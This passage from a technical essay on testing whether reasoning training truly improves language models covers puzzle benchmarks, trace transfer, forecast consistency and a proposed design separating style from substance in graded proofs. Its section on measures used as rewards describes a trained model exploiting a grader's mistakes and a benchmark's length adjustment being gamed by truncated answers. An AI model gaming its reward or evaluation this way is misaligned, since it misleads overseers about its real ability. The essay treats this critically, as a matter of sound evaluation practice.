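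Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had originally marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. They now include only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Their main result for River Crossing still holds, because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

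Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory.

The two sides measure different abilities. Suppose a model knows the right method and makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time. It will complete 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of ten-disk puzzles. Its accuracy collapses even though its method stays the same. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they turned off random sampling, but a model can make occasional slips without randomness. The collapse is therefore good evidence that these models could not carry out long procedures reliably, and weaker evidence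 that they lacked the method.

The study also provides little evidence about training. It compares one Claude model's answers with and without thinking. Its comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is closer to a comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning, but each had further training of its own.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing experiments. According to The Decoder, the replication largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed the interpretation. In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati also thinks newer models have pushed the limit further, though unevenly. Bubeck is probably right that the old thresholds no longer apply, given how much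 models have improved at long mathematical problems. A new run of the puzzles would take little compute and would show where the limit is now, but the Quanta article cites none.

### Handing an unfinished trace to another model

A sound partial solution should be useful to someone else. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned this idea into a test and a training reward. They cut a trace short and have a second model, the receiver, continue it. The trace transfers if the receiver reaches the right answer. The test resembles sufficiency, except that the receiver has to finish an incomplete trace.

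In training, the researchers kept a random 30% to 90% of each trace. The reward was

R = a × R_answer + R_format + t × R_transfer,

where R_answer is 1 if the model's own answer is right and R_transfer is 1 if the receiver's is. They set a to 0.1 and t to 1, so the receiver's success counted ten times as much as the model's own. The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the receiver was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy for a single answer and for the most common of 64 answers.

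| | MATH-500, single answer | MATH-500, most common of 64 | AIME 2024, single answer | AIME 2024, most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0% | 82.6% | 9.8% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 76.2% | 82.2% | 11.6% | 18.9% |
| RLVR with transfer reward | 77.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The paper's summary reports a 3.6-point gain over RLVR on MATH-500 when the most common of 64 answers is scored. Its detailed results show a gain of 2.0 points with 64 answers and 3.6 points with 16.

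More important for claims about training, late in ordinary RLVR the receiver became less successful at finishing the model's traces, although the model's own accuracy remained stable. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed that the traces had become less useful to another reader.

A small receiver may have more trouble following sound steps if the model starts to write in a terser or less familiar style, so the change doesn't have to mean that the reasoning became less valid. The choice of receiver also matters. With a Llama receiver, the transfer reward produced a MATH-500 accuracy of 74.0%, lower than with ordinary RLVR.

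An unsound trace can transfer too. If Trace B is cut after "Strike out the 6 in 16", the receiver can finish the false cancellation and answer 1/4. It may also ignore the trace and simplify the fraction itself. Researchers should therefore compare the receiver's accuracy with and without a trace. If it solves 60% of problems alone, 75% with the starting model's partial traces and 80% with the trained model's, training has raised the traces' contribution from 15 points to 20.

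Another worry is that a trace cut at 90% often already contains the answer, so the receiver only has to copy it. Lee and colleagues' results partly address this, because the transfer reward's advantage was larger when the receiver saw only the first 10% to 30% of the trace, where the answer is less likely to appear. Altering the numbers as well would make the test stricter, because a receiver that continued the false cancellation on 17/74 would get the wrong answer.

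### Supplying a plan or missing facts

A model can fail a problem because it doesn't know a fact, can't find a plan or can't carry one out. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes by giving models part of what they need. Their SPARKLE benchmark adds a plan, a list of relevant facts and a chain of smaller questions to each of 2,564 mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 derived these from reference solutions, and graduate students checked them.

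One problem is to find the whole number n for which 133⁵ + 110⁵ + 84⁵ + 27⁵ = n⁵. The supplied plan is to find the remainder when n is divided by 30, list the numbers with that remainder and test those within a suitable range. The supplied facts include Fermat's little theorem, which implies that n⁵ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 30. Since 133 + 110 + 84 + 27 = 354, n leaves a remainder of 24. The answer is 144, the first such number above 133. A model that succeeds only when given the theorem was missing knowledge, and one that fails even with the plan has trouble carrying out the steps.

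Wang and colleagues compared one model before and after training, which most tests of altered problems don't do. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 40,000 problems, then on 5,700 hard ones with parts of the solution supplied.

| | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Change when given the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.2% | −5.4 points |
| After the first stage | 65.0% | +4.3 points |
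| After the second stage | 67.0% | +4.2 points |

Plans lowered the starting model's accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The trained models did about as well with a plan as without one, or slightly better, except on AIME 2024. There, the final model's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 47.9%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The conference version of *Beyond Accuracy* adds that models trained with reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than SFT models.

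Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model better at using knowledge and more flexible in following plans. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to handle the prompt. The starting model scored 44.0% on MATH-500 in their tests, about 20 points below its score in Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised evaluation. A model that already handles the prompt poorly may do worse when the prompt gets longer, whatever the extra text contains. Supplying facts of the same length from an unrelated problem would test this. If those facts lowered the starting model's score as much as the relevant facts did, the drop had little to do with using knowledge.

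On AIME 2024, the final model solved 50.4% of the original problems but answered every subquestion correctly for only 17.5%. Training improved both figures, which were 16.7% and 3.3% for the starting model. The gap could mean that many right answers rest on incomplete understanding, but getting every subquestion right is a strict standard. With five subquestions per problem, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time will get all five right only 17% of the time. A model may also solve a problem using a method that doesn't involve some of the subquestions.

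### Forecasts and moral questions

All these tests need a known right answer. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about next year, and people disagree about the answers to many moral questions. In both cases, researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

Probabilities must obey rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1, and two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, asked separately, a 60% chance of losing. By its own estimates, a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins is worth 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate loses. Someone who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the result. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024)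 use guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known.

A second check concerns how beliefs change. If a forecaster expects to be at 80% after considering the evidence, it should already be at 80%. In symbols, if p₀ is the probability before and p₁ the probability after, then

E[p₁ | p₀] = p₀.

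Suppose a forecaster at 60% is about to read a report that is equally likely to raise its estimate to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average of the two is still 60%. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a martingale. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by fitting a line to many belief changes,

p₁ − p₀ = α + β × p₀.

For a rational forecaster, β is zero. If a model moves from 70% to 80% on one question and from 30% to 20% on another, β is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because its reasoning pushes it further in the direction it already leaned. The researchers found this pattern, which they call belief entrenchment, across many models and in subjects including forecasting and value-laden questions.

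A model can be entrenched and still score near zero. If its first estimates contain random error, the later ones will tend to move back towards the middle, which makes β negative and can cancel out the effect of entrenchment. Averaging several samples of the first estimate would reduce this error.

Consistency is necessary for good reasoning but far from sufficient. A forecaster that assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question gives each event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1. Its forecasts never change, so it also passes the martingale test. It fails only when the questions are related in certain ways, such as when three candidates compete for one post and it gives each of them 50%. Yet its forecasts are useless. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and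 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. The forecaster that always assigns 50% scores 0.25, while one that assigns 80% to events that happen 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Training that rewarded consistency alone could teach a model to give more forecasts of 50%.

Moral judgments have the same difficulty. A model should give the same verdict on two workplace disputes that differ only in the names of the people involved, but a model that always rules for the employer will pass this test as easily as one that bases its verdict on the facts.

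*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the reasoning itself. It has 1,000 moral scenarios, each with expert criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, such as identifying who is affected and weighing the trade-offs. This can reveal omissions that a consistency check would miss, but it brings back the problems of grading text. A longer trace has more chances to mention each consideration, and a model can list a consideration without letting it affect the verdict. To test whether a consideration affected the verdict, a researcher could remove the relevant fact from the scenario and check whether the verdict changes.

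These three works compare finished models or ways of using them, and none isolates the effect of a training run. Researchers could apply the same tests to a model before and after training. With forecasting questions that have since resolved, they could also check whether greater consistency came with greater accuracy. The questions would have to resolve after the model's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have learned the outcomes from that data. This check wouldn't work for moral questions, which have no outcomes to compare the answers with.

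## A study design that separates better reasoning from changed style

A proof problem, like a moral question, has no short answer that a program can compare with a key. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on proof problems and claims that the training improved its reasoning, because experts graded the trained model's traces higher than the starting model's. But the starting model's traces were terse and hedged, while the trained model's are long and confident, with headings and numbered claims. Either better steps or the new style could explain the higher grades.

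The claim needs a definite meaning before anyone can test it. Here it will mean that the trained model writes a valid trace more often on new competition problems. (A claim about causal use would require cutting or corrupting the traces.) The two explanations predict different results on these measurements:

| Measurement | If only the style changed | If only validity improved |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of the two models' steps, in the same style | Equal | Higher for the trained model |
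| Grades of the same steps, in the two styles | Higher in the new style | Equal |
| Share of planted errors that raters catch | May be lower in the new style | Equal |
| Attempts to "prove" false statements | As common as before | Rarer |

Training can change both the steps and the style, so the study should estimate the size of each effect.

### Exchanging the styles

The central experiment uses one trace per problem from each model. A rewriter, usually another language model, rewrites each trace in the other model's style while keeping its steps. Blinded experts then grade all four versions.

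*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test language models as reviewers of scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference submissions in opposing styles, under rules that kept the content, length and structure the same. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, and the confident ones had 0.8. The reviewing models consistently favoured confident writing. Differences between native-sounding and non-native-sounding English mattered much less.

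Style may affect grading less in mathematics. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) had two older models grade the same answers written in different styles and told them to ignore the writing. Informal wording lowered essay scores by up to 1.9 points out of 10 but had little effect on scores in mathematics or programming. However, the study had only 20 questions per subject, and some of the mathematics was as simple as solving for x, which a grader can check quickly. A long proof is harder to check, so its style could influence the score more.

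The rewriter needs specific instructions, because a general request to imitate a style can change the content too. The researchers could measure the length, headings, hedges and reflective phrases in each model's traces, then confirm that the rewrites match. They also have to decide what counts as style. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared shorter and longer traces in which the same model followed the same plan. For most reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. Where longer traces did better, the extra text contained more checking, while elaboration and restatement did not help. The rewriter should therefore keep every calculation that tests a result, but it can add or remove "Let me double-check" where no check follows.

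Each expert should grade only one version of a problem, since someone who has already found a flaw will recognise it in another version. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to grade each argument on its merits, whether or not it resembled a reference solution, which matters here because training may teach the model different methods. Experts should also be able to abstain, as Dekoninck and colleagues allowed when a proof was too convoluted, but the researchers must count abstentions for each version. If experts skip the most confusing traces in the old style, the average grade for that style will be too high.

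### A worked example

Suppose the average grades, out of 7, are as follows.

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's steps | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Trained model's steps | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The new style raises the score of the starting model's steps by 0.8 points and the trained model's by 1.2, so the average style effect is 1.0. The trained model's steps score 0.4 points higher than the starting model's in the old style and 0.8 higher in the new style, so the average substance effect is 0.6. The interaction is the difference between the two style gains, 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

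The laboratory originally compared scores of 3.0 and 4.6, a gain of 1.6 points. In this design, the style effect and the substance effect always add up to that gain. The training did improve the steps, but only 0.6 of the 1.6 points came from that improvement.

The interaction could mean that a clear layout helps readers appreciate a sound argument more than a weak one, or the rewriting could have produced it. Suppose awkward wording lowers the score of every rewritten trace by 0.2 points. Only the exchanged versions were rewritten, so without this damage they would have scored 4.0 and 3.6. The style effect would then be 1.0 for both models' steps, and the interaction would be zero. Uniform damage can therefore create the whole interaction without changing either main effect.

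### When the rewriter changes more than the style

Rewriting can change one model's traces more than the other's, because rougher text gives the rewriter more to correct. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this problem using reward models, which predict human approval. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening so that each review began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as though starting with a vowel had lowered the score.

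They solve this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original form. The restored review began with a vowel again, had no typos and still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening letter had no effect. In the proof study, the rewriter would put the starting model's trace into the new style and then back into the old, and this restored trace would serve as the old-style version.

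This correction works if the rewriter's side effects on the score are additive and the same in both directions. For proofs, the effects can differ by direction, because the rewriter may supply a missing justification when it expands a terse trace and drop a necessary case when it shortens a full one.

Double rewriting also can't stop the rewriter from distorting the estimate of the substance effect. Suppose 40% of the starting model's traces and 50% of the trained model's are sound, and the rewriter silently repairs a quarter of the unsound ones in each group. The shares become 55% and 62.5%, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. If the rewriter instead breaks a quarter of the sound traces, the shares fall to 30% and 37.5%, and the difference is again 7.5 points. The researchers therefore have to check the steps themselves.

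For arithmetic, Wang and Reid turn each trace into a graph. Each intermediate calculation is a point, and arrows show which results it depends on. In Trace A, 1/4 depends on both 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Two traces match if they have the same calculations, values and dependencies. This method doesn't cover most proofs, because their steps are claims rather than calculations. For those, an expert can list each claim, its justification and the earlier claims it uses, then compare the lists from before and after rewriting.

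Automatic similarity measures are too coarse for this purpose. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report similarities of at least 0.997 out of 1 between the original papers and their rewrites, but a proof with one reversed inequality would probably score about as high. Their factual consistency score was lowest for the cautious rewrites, at 0.895. It rose to 0.935 when they removed the hedging and emphatic expressions, so part of the apparent loss of content was a change of style.

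Human checkers need the right expertise. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) used a sensible scale for auditing rewritten traces ("pass", "problem" or "unsure"), but the auditors were two relatives of the author with no technical background, and one marked a rewrite "unsure" partly because of an unfamiliar term. For proofs, the checkers should be mathematicians who don't also grade the traces. If a rewrite fails, the researchers should drop all four versions of that problem and report how many they dropped for each model.

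A simpler design rewrites every answer in one neutral style before grading. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite every model's proof in a standard format, and a manual check confirmed that Gemini had followed the instructions reliably. This design takes less work, but it can't show how much of the original gain came from style. A standard style also doesn't guarantee equally accurate grading, as the rewritten student answers in *RealMath-Eval* showed.

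### Adjusting for style without rewriting

If rewriting is too expensive, researchers can estimate the effect of style from existing ratings. The best-known example is by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline chatbot. Dubois and colleagues fit the formula

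P(win) = logistic[quality + φ × tanh(d/s) + difficulty].

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. "Quality" is the difference in quality between the two chatbots, and "difficulty" adjusts for the instruction. In the middle term, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has only slightly more effect than a large one. After fitting the formula, the researchers set d to zero and recalculate the probability to estimate how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

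Suppose quality and difficulty together add 0.2 to the trained model's log-odds of winning a comparison, and length adds 0.65. The model then wins 70% of comparisons, because logistic(0.85) = 0.70. Without the length term, it would win 55%, because logistic(0.2) = 0.55.

The adjustment made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its unadjusted win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

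Chatbot Arena later introduced a similar adjustment for its human votes. It covered length, headings, bold text and lists, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Length had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the adjustment.

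These adjustments can also remove real quality that takes more words. If the starting model calls a difficult lemma "obvious" and the trained model proves it, the trained model's trace will be longer because it is better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) provides evidence of this problem. When a model wrote answers designed to be higher quality, people preferred them to the baseline's 66.7% of the time. The automatic judge's raw win rate was close, at 70.2%, but the length-controlled rate was only 49.4%. For concise answers, people preferred them 10.8% of the time, the judge's raw win rate was 16.0%, and length control raised it to 35.2%. People may themselves be biased towards long answers, so their preferences are an imperfect standard, but the correction seems to have gone too far in both cases.

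Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that a chain of thought could increase both length and quality. They propose randomised trials as the next step. The rewriting experiment resembles a randomised trial because the researchers choose the style of each version. The statistical method is particularly weak when training changes style drastically. If nearly all the trained model's traces are several times as long as the starting model's, the data contain almost no pairs of traces of similar length, and the result depends on the formula's assumptions.

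A regression can avoid this problem if experts have graded the same proofs. To test whether LLM judges favour models from their own family, Gonzalez and colleagues predicted each judge's score from the experts' score, the judge's identity and whether the judge and the model that wrote the proof came from the same family. In the proof study, researchers could replace the same-family variable with a measure of style. The regression would then show how much style affects the judge's score among proofs that experts grade equally, provided that style doesn't influence the experts too.

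### Planted errors and shared successes

Experts can miss errors, so the study should measure whether they miss more in the new style. The researchers take proofs they know are sound, introduce one error into each, and write each flawed proof in both styles. The experts grade these proofs along with the ordinary traces, without knowing which contain planted errors.

Suppose experts catch 80% of the planted errors in the old style and 65% in the new one. If 60% of a model's traces are unsound, the new style will raise its pass rate by 0.6 × 15 = 9 percentage points just because experts miss more errors.

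In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A study that planted only conspicuous errors could miss this bias, so the planted errors should resemble ones the two models make, such as an omitted case or a theorem used without its conditions.

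The planted step must also fit its surroundings, or experts may notice the edit instead of the error. *LIFT* (2025) has a model restate a false fact in the style of the step it replaces, and gives the model 16 examples to follow. The researchers should also make harmless edits to other proofs. If experts reject many of these proofs, they are reacting to signs of editing.

The study should also compare proofs on problems that both models answered correctly, to rule out accuracy as the source of the higher grades. This requires some problems that ask for a short answer as well as a proof, such as "Find all such n and prove that there are no others." The comparison shouldn't include pure proof problems, because researchers would have to use the grades themselves to decide which ones both models solved.

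### Agreement between different methods

Several measures can rise together because they share a bias. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out a classic test for this from psychology. The test involves measuring at least two traits (characteristics such as honesty), each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree, which is called convergent validation. Measures of different traits should agree less, even when the method is the same, which is called discriminant validation.

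One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. The ratings apparently depended more on how well liked a child was than on the child's courtesy or honesty.

In the proof study, the traits could be validity and polish, and the two methods could be ratings by experts and ratings by an LLM judge. Suppose the correlations are as follows.

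| | Experts: validity | Experts: polish | LLM judge: validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: polish | 0.30 | | |
| LLM judge: validity | 0.60 | 0.35 | |
| LLM judge: polish | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The judge's validity scores correlate fairly well with the experts', at 0.60, but more strongly with the judge's own polish scores, at 0.75. The experts' validity and polish scores correlate at only 0.30. The judge therefore fails the discriminant test, and a rise in its validity score could come from polish. A paper that reported only the 0.60 correlation would hide this problem. Chehbouni and colleagues report that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validation, and that judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

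Campbell and Fiske stress that the methods should be as independent as possible, and two LLM judges with similar training don't meet that standard. A better second method is to ask the models to prove false statements, as *Beyond Benchmarks* does with altered results from recent mathematics papers. Any claimed proof of a false statement is wrong, so nobody has to judge its steps. The models should also receive the true versions, because training might only make a model more sceptical. When asked for a verdict on both kinds, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones. Better reasoning should raise the combined score, while more scepticism alone would raise the score on false statements and lower the score on true ones.

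### Sample size and registration

The number of problems depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. For each problem, they calculate the substance effect, which is how much higher the trained model's steps score than the starting model's, averaged over the two styles. If s is the standard deviation of these values and d is the true average effect, the study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² = 7.84 × s²/d²

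problems. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. With s = 3 and d = 0.6, n is 7.84 × 9/0.36 = 196. To detect an effect half as large, the study would need 784 problems.

Adding raters helps much less than adding problems. The experts who graded proofs for Ma and colleagues agreed closely enough to imply that each expert's random error was only about 0.7 points. Having two experts grade every version would halve the variance from this error, but it would reduce the required number of problems only from 196 to about 191, because most of the variation comes from the problems and the models' attempts at them.

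With four versions of each problem, 196 problems require 784 gradings. At the pace of Gonzalez and colleagues' experts, that would take about 600 hours. Existing competitions are much smaller. *Beyond Benchmarks* covers proof competitions with 6 to 12 problems each and warns that these can't be used to compare models reliably. The problems must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement, since GPT-5.5 already scores 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

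The researchers should register their plan publicly before collecting grades, because a study with this many measures offers many chances to find a favourable result by luck. If training had no effect on any of ten independent measures, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one reached the 5% significance level. In the plan, the researchers should name one main outcome, here the substance effect on experts' grades, and specify the problems, prompts, rewriting instructions, rules for dropping failed rewrites and number of gradings. They should also state what result would count against the claim. For example, the laboratory might agree to withdraw the claim if the substance effect is below 0.3 points and the style effect accounts for the rest of the improvement.

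A registered plan also makes later changes visible. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* added cases to its audit after receiving one rater's first verdicts. The paper discloses this, but without a registered plan, readers depend on such disclosures. A small pilot should come first, because a rubric's wording can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, small problems of phrasing often misled the automated judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human graders.

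### When the measure was also the reward

A measure becomes much weaker evidence once training has rewarded it. This applies to the scores for causal use and sufficiency that Yu and colleagues added to the reward. Ma and colleagues present their ProofGrader as a promising reward for training models to write proofs. If the laboratory used it that way, a higher ProofGrader score would show that the model had learned to earn the reward, but not whether it did so by writing sounder proofs or by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

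Correcting a known bias doesn't solve this, because the correction can be exploited too. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but left intact some that compared well with the baseline's. The truncated set won only 3.7% of comparisons, but an early version of the length adjustment attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the score to 25.9%. A safeguard in the final version reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

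The laboratory therefore needs a second measure that wasn't used in training. It should work by a different method, since another LLM judge with the same rubric may share the first one's weaknesses. Blinded expert grades or proofs in a formal language would work. The laboratory also shouldn't use the second measure to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to release, because picking the best of 20 checkpoints by their scores favours those that benefit from the measure's errors.

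Training on reasoning traces can change how a model's own traces look without changing its behaviour. *MiraMind* (2025), a paper on reasoning about mental health, rewrites its training traces to remove backtracking and present a single line of argument under subtitles. A model trained on them will probably write tidier traces, which will score higher on a rubric that rewards linear structure even if the model's judgments are no sounder.

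### What outsiders cannot test

Only the developer can run the whole study on a leading commercial model, because outsiders don't have the raw traces and usually don't have the starting model. Without the starting model, they can't attribute an improvement to a particular stage of training.

Substitutes for the raw trace are of limited use. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) describes a method of improving LLM raters that requires full access to a model's thinking tokens, and tests explanations written after the decision as an alternative. Such explanations may help train a rater, but they are new texts and can omit errors in the original trace. Summaries have the same drawback. If a company shows users only a summary of the trace, the rewriting has already changed the style and possibly the steps, and nobody outside the company can compare the summary with the original.

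Outsiders can still run the tests that use exchanged styles, planted errors and false statements on the finished proofs a model gives its users. By comparing two released versions of a model, they can find out whether the newer one writes sounder proofs, but not whether its hidden reasoning improved or which part of the training was responsible. To answer those questions, they would need the starting model, the trained model and the raw traces of both, which a laboratory could provide under a confidentiality agreement.
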